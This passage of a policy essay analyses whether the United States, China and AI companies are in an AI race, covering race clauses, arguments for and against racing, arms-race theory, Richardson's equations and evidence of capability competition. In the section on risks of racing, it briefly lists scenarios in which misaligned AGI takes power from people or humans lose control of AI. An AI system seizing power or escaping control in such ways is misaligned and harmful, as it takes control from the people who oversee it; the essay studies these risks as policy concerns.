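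In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, suggests why the texts are vague. Abiri argues that competition limits what governments will regulate at home and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". A government that fears falling behind will sign only what leaves it free to keep going. If that is right, better drafting would not help until that fear subsides, because governments would refuse to sign a more precise text. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* was similarly pessimistic two months before the Beijing principles, observing that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself", whatever people said in public.

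Another charge is that such promises are self-serving, since whoever is behind in a race gains if everyone agrees to slow down. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so China has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that rivalry in AI is a mistake. Xiao's essay gives this suspicion some support. Xiao contrasts a vision of AI built on "export controls, alliance networks and geopolitical competition" with one in which AI is a global public good. A US government that took this advice would start by relaxing its controls, but Xiao asks for no comparable concession from China.

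American opponents of regulation make the accusation openly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the reaction in 2026 when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a policy group, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Kelly has a conflict of interest, since Meta funds his group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

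The timing of the Beijing clause counts against this theory. The clause came more than three years before the chip controls, although the United States had begun to restrict sales to the Chinese company Huawei in the same month as the clause. Xiao also argues against racing while describing China as "one of the world's leading AI powers". A country that believes it has nearly caught up has less to gain from a general slowdown than one that is far behind.

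The charges of emptiness and self-interest are also hard to reconcile. A clause that binds no one cannot slow the leader down, so it does little for whoever is behind, except perhaps as propaganda. Self-interest is a weak objection to a promise in any case. Nobody expects states to keep agreements that hurt them, so a promise that suits the party making it is more likely to last. Emptiness is the more serious charge, because anyone can check it by reading the text, while motives can only be guessed at.

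### The race is real, and the responsible course is to win it

For people who hold this view, a promise not to race is dangerous exactly when someone takes it seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning more carefully than most of its supporters do. It rests on four assumptions:

- AGI, or something about as powerful, is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and arms to dominate everyone else.
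- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or is likely to.

Given all four, a country that holds back while its rival races ends up worse off than in any other case. It could safely keep its promise only if it trusted the rival completely, and none of the declarations so far gives it a way to check whether the rival is holding back too.

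US officials make the argument much more bluntly. The Trump administration's plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* summarises its premise as a contest with one finish line and one victor. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri).

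These officials do not all want to win the same thing. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a distraction, according to Transformer. This is a competition for customers, which has no end point. It leads to the opposite policy on chips, because a country racing to AGI should keep its best chips from its rival, while a country competing for customers should sell them. Under Sacks's definition, promising not to race would mean promising not to export, which no trading country would do.

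#### The argument from democracy

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, defend racing as a way to protect free societies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert positions, quotes Amodei as writing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

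Amodei pairs this with a strategy that Transformer traces to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. A coalition of democracies would scale up its AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they liberalised, and confront them with a stronger military if they refused. In the best case, the plan ends in what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

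Safety is part of this argument. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace founded Anthropic, and a lead over one's rivals can leave time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was widely read in Washington, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety work and still finish first, which a country level with its rival can't do. Aschenbrenner did want an agreement with China eventually. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for a regime of safety rules and non-proliferation. Aschenbrenner and the drafters of race clauses therefore disagree mainly about whether the agreement should come before or after one country takes the lead.

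Speed also looks less reckless if AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, because every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, may depend on having capable systems to study and to use as research assistants. In that case, a slowdown would delay safety work too. There is also some evidence that a leader can hold a rival back. Babic and Wong (2026) quote Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, as finding that export controls have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

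#### What the winner would have to do

Some critics doubt that winning the race would bring the lasting advantage the argument assumes. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI is very important but argues that the first to reach superintelligence would not win for good. It predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind any American superintelligence, as other countries followed the American atomic bomb. Babic and Wong also object to treating the contest as a two-player race in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

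Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, examine Aschenbrenner's plan step by step. China would have to refrain from intervening while the United States built superintelligence, despite having every reason to fear the result. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without causing unacceptable harm. A monopoly on superintelligence might also tempt someone in the United States to become a dictator. Finally, the US government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in an administration that wants "global AI dominance".

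This last objection seems the most damaging, because it holds even if the United States would win. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. That would be hard to arrange, because the leader is in practice several American companies competing with one another. A company that paused for six months would lose its own lead to a competitor, even if the United States stayed ahead of China. A government could order them all to pause together, but is unlikely to if it regards regulation as a handicap in the race.

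*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post about one of Amodei's essays, warns that other countries may take one side's preparations as aggression and respond in kind, so that a defensive build-up produces the threat it was meant to counter. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Amodei could reply that if China is already hostile and already building, American restraint would reassure no one and would only leave the democracies weaker. Which view is right depends largely on what China is doing.

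### Racing is avoidable or self-defeating

Opponents of racing often treat three independent arguments as one. The first is that China is not in the race that Americans describe. The second is that the race is not a good reason to drop safety rules, even if China is racing as fast as it can. The third is that racing would be a mistake even if most of what its supporters believe is true.

#### A race that began as a fiction

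Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI governance, argues that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, and the story of a race for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is a real race to AGI, but that it is mostly between American companies, and makes the same case in a later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

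Transformer's account of how the story spread draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. American worry grew sharply in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That same year, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, a general concern within the government about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China.

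Transformer finds that the Chinese government thinks of AI as something like electricity, a technology to spread through the economy. The national "AI+" plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control. That last point is probably the best evidence of the three, because a government can leave a secret programme out of its published plans but would have trouble hiding a project that used most of its scarce advanced chips.

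Companies that profit from the race story may still be right about China, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who tell it are sincere. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and finds no real regulation of either (Ferguson 2026). A story that started as a fiction in 2017 may no longer be one nine years later. Rendall and colleagues, who largely share Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading, say only that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and they warn that it may feel forced to start.

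Because of that warning, many in this camp treat talk of a race as harmful in itself. The *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* anthology gathers essays by diplomats, academics and others. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises their shared concern, which is that the arms-race picture has the power "to become self-fulfilling", whether or not it is accurate. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the anthology, accepts that countries will compete over AI and objects only to calling the competition an arms race. Two contributors who worked on the Paris AI summit, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, reject the idea of a race altogether.

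Transformer reports one concrete case of the harm. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Tsinghua CISS says more generally that sharing information becomes politically awkward once people think of AI as a contest. Xiao (2026), in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*, adds that no nation independently controls the supply chains, research and talent that AI depends on. The Shanghai complaint is a single secondhand anecdote, but it is believable because it mirrors what American officials say about China.

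If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, many race clauses are addressed to the wrong people. A declaration against a race between countries does nothing about Californian companies competing to launch products first. Asilomar principle 5 comes closer to the right audience because it addresses "teams". A public warning against a race also implies that one is likely, so a badly worded clause could spread the belief it was meant to counter.

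#### The race as a reason to drop safety rules

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* leaves open whether the race is real and examines what people use it to justify. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Both governments and companies have found the idea useful. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but the ban never became law.

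Transformer gives more examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the US government on the 2025 plan mentions China more than thirty times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others.

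According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three false assumptions: that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that regulation would slow innovation substantially, and that the country would end up more secure. A lead would not last, because AI capabilities spread within months. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and Abiri credits environmental standards with producing Tesla and BYD. On security, Abiri considers three time spans, a scheme borrowed from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Without rules, the near-term danger is cyberattacks and mass disinformation, the next is the spread of the ability to make biological weapons, and the last is AGI that nobody can control. Rivals would suffer from all of these too, which is why Abiri uses the phrase "mutually assured".

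The claim about innovation looks like the weakest of the three. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that redesigns an engine to meet an emissions standard has a better engine to sell for years, whereas a developer that holds back a model for testing may only release it later. Regulation could still be worth the delay, and Abiri's argument would be more convincing if it included that drawback.

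The claim about lasting leads can also support either side. If rivals catch up within months, racing achieves very little. But a supporter of racing would say that a narrow gap is exactly when slowing down is too risky, particularly if the next few months could bring a decisive breakthrough. Abiri's point is stronger against people who expect ordinary progress than against people who expect AI to start improving itself.

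People sometimes use talk of a race to argue for more rules, not fewer. The Biden administration used it to support strict controls on chip exports, and Anthropic still does. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Since both sides can use the same story to argue for tightening or loosening the same controls, it probably adds little to either argument.

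The Regulation Sacrifice threatens a voluntary promise more directly than any rival does. A company that has pledged to test its models needs a government that does not see testing as helping China. Otherwise officials, as well as investors, will tell the company that keeping its pledge is unpatriotic.

#### A race that the winner would also lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting all four assumptions behind the case for racing. They argue that racing is still against a country's own interest, because it means giving up some safety for speed while several separate catastrophes are possible:

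- AGI whose goals differ from those of its makers takes power from people.
- A small group uses obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A rival that expects to lose starts a war to prevent it.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it breaks down.
- People hand over decisions to AI systems little by little, under pressure of competition, until they no longer control the outcome.

These risks depend on different assumptions, so a reader who finds one silly has little reason to dismiss the rest. Most of them would threaten the winner of the race as well as the losers.

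Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts an AI race with other states may be overtaken, and that the United States is not guaranteed to win. A race could also lead to war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they would win. Fear of a sudden shift in power could also make both quick to attack in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

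Rendall and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over harmless-looking data centres, and that most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

The remaining danger, which older arms races did not pose, is that people lose control of AI altogether. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. It also changes how much risk officials will tolerate. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and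 warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

A supporter of racing can fairly reply that even if a race would be worse for everyone than no race, it does not follow that one country should stop while another carries on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races. This is a reasonable answer for the two countries that matter most at present, though the decision then depends on a judgement about China that outsiders make with poor information.

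Rendall and colleagues' own analysis raises a harder problem, which is that if many actors can build superintelligence, the least cautious of them determines the outcome. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so even a treaty with inspectors might only delay it. Partly for this reason, they put more hope in joint safety research, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to keep control of it.

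Two of the three people who wrote the October 2026 paper also wrote the earlier one, so the two papers should count as one line of argument. Neither paper claims that a declaration alone would be enough. But if they are right that racing harms the racer, each side can keep a promise not to race by following its own interest, provided it believes that the other side sees the danger too. A declaration might help create that belief, which is a better argument for soft law than most of its defenders make.

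### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and evidence is unlikely to settle that part. Evidence is more likely to help answer four of the other disputed questions.

1. **Is there a race?** Ó hÉigeartaigh and Amodei cannot both be right about what China is trying to do. The answer may also differ for companies and for states, and for AGI and for weapons.
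2. **Can a bare promise hold?** Soft-law defenders need some way for words without penalties to affect a party that is tempted to break them. Critics need to explain why parties ever keep such promises.
3. **Have promises changed conduct?** This is a matter of record for the companies and governments that have made them, although a party that behaved well after signing may have intended to behave well anyway.
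4. **What would make a promise binding?** Even someone who wants to win the race might accept a limit if a rival's compliance were visible. Someone who distrusts all declarations should be able to say what additional term would change their mind.

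## What counts as a race, and whether one is under way

Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the race between the United States and China as largely a fiction, while American officials base policy on it. They disagree about both China and what "race" means. Political scientists have argued for decades over how to tell an arms race from ordinary military preparation, and some of their definitions include conditions that an outsider can check.

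### What turns a build-up into a race

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Growth alone does not qualify, since a government may build warships to keep its shipyards busy or because it thinks it needs a certain number regardless of what others do. The US Navy expanded in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without regard to any other navy, so Huntington does not count that expansion as an arms race. His list of thirteen races includes the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912.

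Huntington also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries. He argued that either the countries are not reacting to one another, or the general race is several two-sided races. By this standard, a "global AI race" is too vague to test, and the question has to be whether particular pairs are racing, such as the United States and China or two named companies.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace quantified what counts as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, summarises Wallace's criteria. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent, and the rivalry, rather than domestic factors, must be driving the growth. A budget growing at 5 per cent a year doubles in about fourteen years, while one growing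 at 25 per cent doubles in just over three.

The strategist Colin Gray doubted that such lines could be drawn at all. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had named each other as chief adversary, watched each other's weapons closely and carefully tracked who was ahead, but argued that none of this made their relationship an arms race. He suggested that the concept might be "mainly metaphor". Yet he seems to have found the word hard to avoid, since the same essay accepts that there was a race, in which the Americans had jogged while the Soviets ran.

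Gray's evidence on how the two sides reacted to each other is more useful than the argument about the label. Soviet planners worked to a five-year cycle and "lumbered" more than they countered specific American moves. They responded to the overall level of American defence spending and to the technical details of particular weapons, but much less to any single major programme. Someone looking for reaction in AI might therefore learn more from total budgets and borrowed techniques than from searching for a Chinese response to each American project.

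Charles Glaser, another political scientist, asks whether a build-up is wise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* quotes his term "suboptimal arming", for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". Writers on AI often merge this question with whether a race exists. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even selfishly, but concedes that they are visibly racing and say so. They could therefore meet Huntington's definition of a race even if none of them should be racing.

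These definitions all describe rivals who have identified each other, react to each other, and move unusually fast. Malice is not a shared element, because "mutual fears" are enough under Huntington's definition.

### How two cautious states can end up racing

The security dilemma explains how fear alone can drive an arms race. In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. SIPRI adds that a state may arm in response because it doesn't know its rival's true intentions, and that the resulting spiral raises the chance of armed conflict. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it, and both sides ended up with a weapon that increased suffering and gave neither a significant advantage.

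Glaser notes that making a rival less secure can deter an attack, and that arming is sometimes rational even if the rival will arm in return. Arming does damage when the rival's response leaves both sides having spent more and neither safer.

AI makes the dilemma worse because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, will also find flaws in other countries' software, and an observer abroad can't tell which use its owners intend. Speed is another difficulty. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if a rival handed decisions to machines that made them faster than people do, "even if they're bad". An army that prefers to keep people in charge might automate anyway, for fear that the other side will do so first.

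### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, expressed this mechanism in two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the levels of arms of two states, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms ky and lx represent each state's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by represent restraint, because the arms a state already has cost money and make it less willing to buy more. The constants g and h represent grievance or ambition, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

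Both sides settle at a stable level of arms if the product of their restraint terms, ab, exceeds the product of their reaction terms, kl. Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and both states start from zero. If k = l = 0.5, each side stops growing when x = 0.5x + 10, so both settle at 20. If k = l = 1.2, each side's growth is 0.2x + 10, which is positive at any level of arms and increases as the level rises, so there is no stable level.

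| Years since the start | Arms of each side, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319.5 |

After one year the two cases look fairly similar. An observer who saw only that year's growth could not tell which build-up would level off, because that depends on how strongly each side reacts.

A declaration of goodwill mainly lowers g and h. If it halved both to 5, the stable pair would settle at 10 instead of 20, but the runaway pair would still reach about 160 after ten years, instead of 320, and keep climbing. To stop a runaway race, a pledge has to lower k and l, the strength of reaction, or raise a and b. With g and h at 10, the runaway pair would settle at 50 if both sides cut their reaction from 1.2 to 0.8. A rule that made every new system more expensive, for example by requiring long safety tests, could raise a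 and b. If it raised both to 1.5 and reaction stayed at 1.2, the pair would settle at about 33.

One side can also end the race alone. If the first state stops reacting, so that k = 0, its arms settle at 10 and its rival's at 22. These levels are stable, but the first state has less than half of its rival's arms, which is what people who want to win the race fear. A pledge that both sides could accept has to lower k and l together, and each side will want some reason to believe that the other has lowered its own.

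The equations are useful for thinking about races but can't forecast much. Gray complained of "particularly mindless" mechanical models, and real governments change their minds in ways that fixed constants don't capture. For AI, the term ky has a further problem. It would be positive if a state sped up because it feared its rival's progress, but also if it simply copied the rival's published research. Only the first is the kind of reaction that matters for a race clause.

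### Whether "arms race" is the wrong name

Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, holds that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre bases the objection on the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its largest effects on national power may come through civilian industry. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by 7 per cent in Russia, and military power followed economic power. Bennett School (2026) also compares AI with electricity and telecommunications, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies work for profit and are not building weapons.

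Scharre also applied Wallace's spending test. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent. He called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which what matters is whose armed forces learn to use the technology well.

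This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Wallace's test is about growth, which a share of the budget doesn't measure. Spending on military AI could double every two years from a small base and still be tiny compared with spending on ships and salaries. Software is also cheap compared with the hardware it controls, so a small budget line can change what an expensive fleet does. Scharre acknowledges that AI spending is hard to count but still concludes that it is "nowhere near" the level of an arms race.

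There is also a historical reply to the objection about general-purpose technology. The first race on Huntington's list is the naval rivalry between France and England from 1840 to 1866, which later centred on steamships and ironclads, according to the editors' notes in a 1987 reprint. Steam was a general-purpose technology that drove mills and railways. Few people would say that France and England were in a "steam arms race", yet they raced to build steam warships. In the same way, states could race to build autonomous weapons while most AI was used in offices and hospitals.

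The boundary between the two is also becoming less clear. Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in defence technology and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military customers, with companies moving between the two markets. A study by Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter, summarised in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, takes a middle position. It finds that governments mix economic, security and status motives, and rarely use the chances they have to cooperate across borders.

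Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that "race" is the wrong word because it implies a finish line and AI has none. This is a good objection to the White House plan, which compares AI to the space race. It is a weaker objection to "arms race", because arms races have never had a finish line either. The word "race" fits AGI best, since people who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance do have an end point in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a race requires an end point, and they remark that "there is no GDP race" because GDP has no such goal.

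On balance, the critics are right that "AI arms race" is a bad name for the whole field. But their arguments don't rule out an arms race between states in particular AI weapons, which is the only kind Asilomar principle 18 covers.

### What one would expect to see

The three readings of "malicious AI race" predict different signs. Under each reading, some signs show only that people are moving fast, which they might do without a rival.

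| Reading | Signs of fast growth | Signs of reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Military AI budgets that grow by more than 10 per cent a year, many new autonomous weapons | A state changes a budget, a design or a rule on human control because of what its rival did |
| Capability race | Rising spending on chips and data centres, short intervals between models | A developer moves a release date, reassigns staff or drops a planned test because of a rival's model |
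| Destructive commercial rivalry | Falling prices, many similar products | Companies match one another's price cuts at a loss, or regions duplicate one another's projects |

Corner-cutting alone is weak evidence of a race. The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was behind schedule in the late 1990s, and its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed nineteen service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The developers were not racing against a foreign aircraft, so a pledge between rivals would not have helped.

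People can also choose the signs of a race that suit their argument. CEPA warns that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

### The arms race reading

The clearest recent sign of a race on the American side is an order that Arbel and Tokson attribute to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems, saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The order is stronger evidence than a slogan because Hegseth lowered the standard of caution and gave the rivalry as his reason. Still, he expressed a determination to outrun a rival without identifying anything the rival has done.

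The budgets are less informative. A rise in AI's share of US defence spending from 0.7 to about 1 per cent would be an increase of over two-fifths, but both figures are so rough that the difference may not reflect a real change. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A single estimate cannot show how fast that spending was growing or whether it was a response to American spending.

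The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of action and reaction. Arbel and Tokson report that both armies use drones that can identify and destroy a target without a person's explicit approval. Huntington's definition covers only peacetime, so it excludes this contest, but the contest could start a race elsewhere. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI weapons are developed in smaller wars, then spread and push the great powers to match them. The paper acknowledges that its two steps, from the battlefield to faster arming and from faster arming to a higher risk of great-power war, are not equally well supported.

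Military AI presents a security dilemma, and the American side has said it wants to race. The evidence that the United States and China are each changing their military AI programmes in response to the other's is much weaker. Public evidence does not support a confident claim that an arms race is under way, but it cannot rule one out either, because both armed forces keep secret the decisions that would reveal one.

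### The capability race reading

#### Among companies

Rough estimates put American investment in AI in 2026 at over $700 billion. Developers release frontier models every few months, and the leading laboratories change places on the performance rankings about once a month. The spending alone doesn't show that there is a race, because a company might spend as heavily without competitors if it expected large enough profits.

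It is easier to see companies reacting to one another in specific cases. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, and o1 confirmed it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

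Arbel and Tokson use these events to show that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. The events are also evidence about racing, but some are stronger evidence than others. Four months is so short that DeepSeek had probably begun work on reasoning before o1 appeared. If so, part of its progress was not a reaction to o1. Meta's war rooms are better evidence, because Meta changed what its staff were working on in response to a rival's release.

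Copying is weaker evidence of a race. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This shows that the companies wanted to catch up cheaply, but a company with no interest in being first might do the same, just as a small manufacturer copies a successful product.

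The evidence supports the view that companies are in a capability race. They know who their rivals are, they move very fast, and at least some of them change course in response to one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the real race to AGI is mostly of this kind and mostly American. Release dates alone cannot show whether the race has made the companies less careful.

#### Between the United States and China

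Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if, in its actions on advanced AI, it aims primarily to get there before others. Such a country would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors.

The United States fits the first half of that description better than the second. The Trump administration has removed safety reporting rules, citing the race, and the president said in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But it has also repeatedly loosened chip export controls, and now allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Selling the chips is more consistent with the competition for customers that Sacks described than with a race to AGI.

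Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. These are reasonable signs of whether governments are racing, but they are little help in judging whether companies are, since companies can race on private money, hire one another's researchers to compete, and give models away to undercut a rival.

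China's computing power is a poor guide to its aims, because China may want to race but lack the means. Arbel and Tokson attribute much of the American lead before o1 to better access to chips, data and the capital needed to train the largest models. American export controls are intended to keep China short of chips.

A lead in performance is harder to keep. Arbel and Tokson say that o1 shifted the contest from computing power towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate, and that DeepSeek mastered the new approach within months. That speed gives American officials a reason to feel pursued, but a follower can stay close by copying and using its chips efficiently, without a national plan to reach AGI first.

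China's intentions therefore have to be inferred from what its government says and pays for. Transformer found that this evidence points to spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review of public statements and investment, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found no support for the view that China is racing to AGI. But the heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Company ambitions and public discussion are weaker evidence of state policy than budgets, though they may be an early sign of a change in that policy.

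A race requires each side to react to the other, and so far most of the visible reaction is American. Most likely, the US government talks as if it were in a race to AGI but acts on that belief inconsistently, while the Chinese government pursues wide use of AI and stays close to the frontier. In terms of Richardson's arms race model, China's reaction to American progress looks weak at the moment. That could change within a year or two, because China's leaders would have strong reason to react more if they came to believe that AGI would give a decisive advantage.

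### The commercial reading

The conditions for a ruinous price war are in place. Many customers treat models as interchangeable and switch to the cheapest, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network because their friends are there. A company therefore struggles to keep its customers when a rival cuts prices. China had such a price war in 2024, and a year later its planning agency was warning provinces not to duplicate one another's investments. Fear of waste extends beyond China, as Chatham House lists growing concern about an AI valuation bubble among the trends of 2026.

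Competition of this sort clearly exists, and the price cuts of 2024 look like reactions to one another. It is harder to show that the rivalry is destructive. Low prices hurt the companies that charge them but help users, and a data centre that seems redundant today may be full next year. The case for calling the rivalry destructive is strongest for China, where the government has complained of waste. Anyone who reads the Beijing clause this way would take that complaint to market and investment regulators, who could act on it without knowing how dangerous the models are.

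## When an unenforced promise can hold

A promise that nobody enforces can still hold if each side prefers to keep it as long as the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. Suppose two AI developers can each be careful and run every safety test before release, or go fast and skip some of them. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and the risk of disaster.

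| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: being careful | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: going fast | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: being careful | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: going fast | 3 | 2 |

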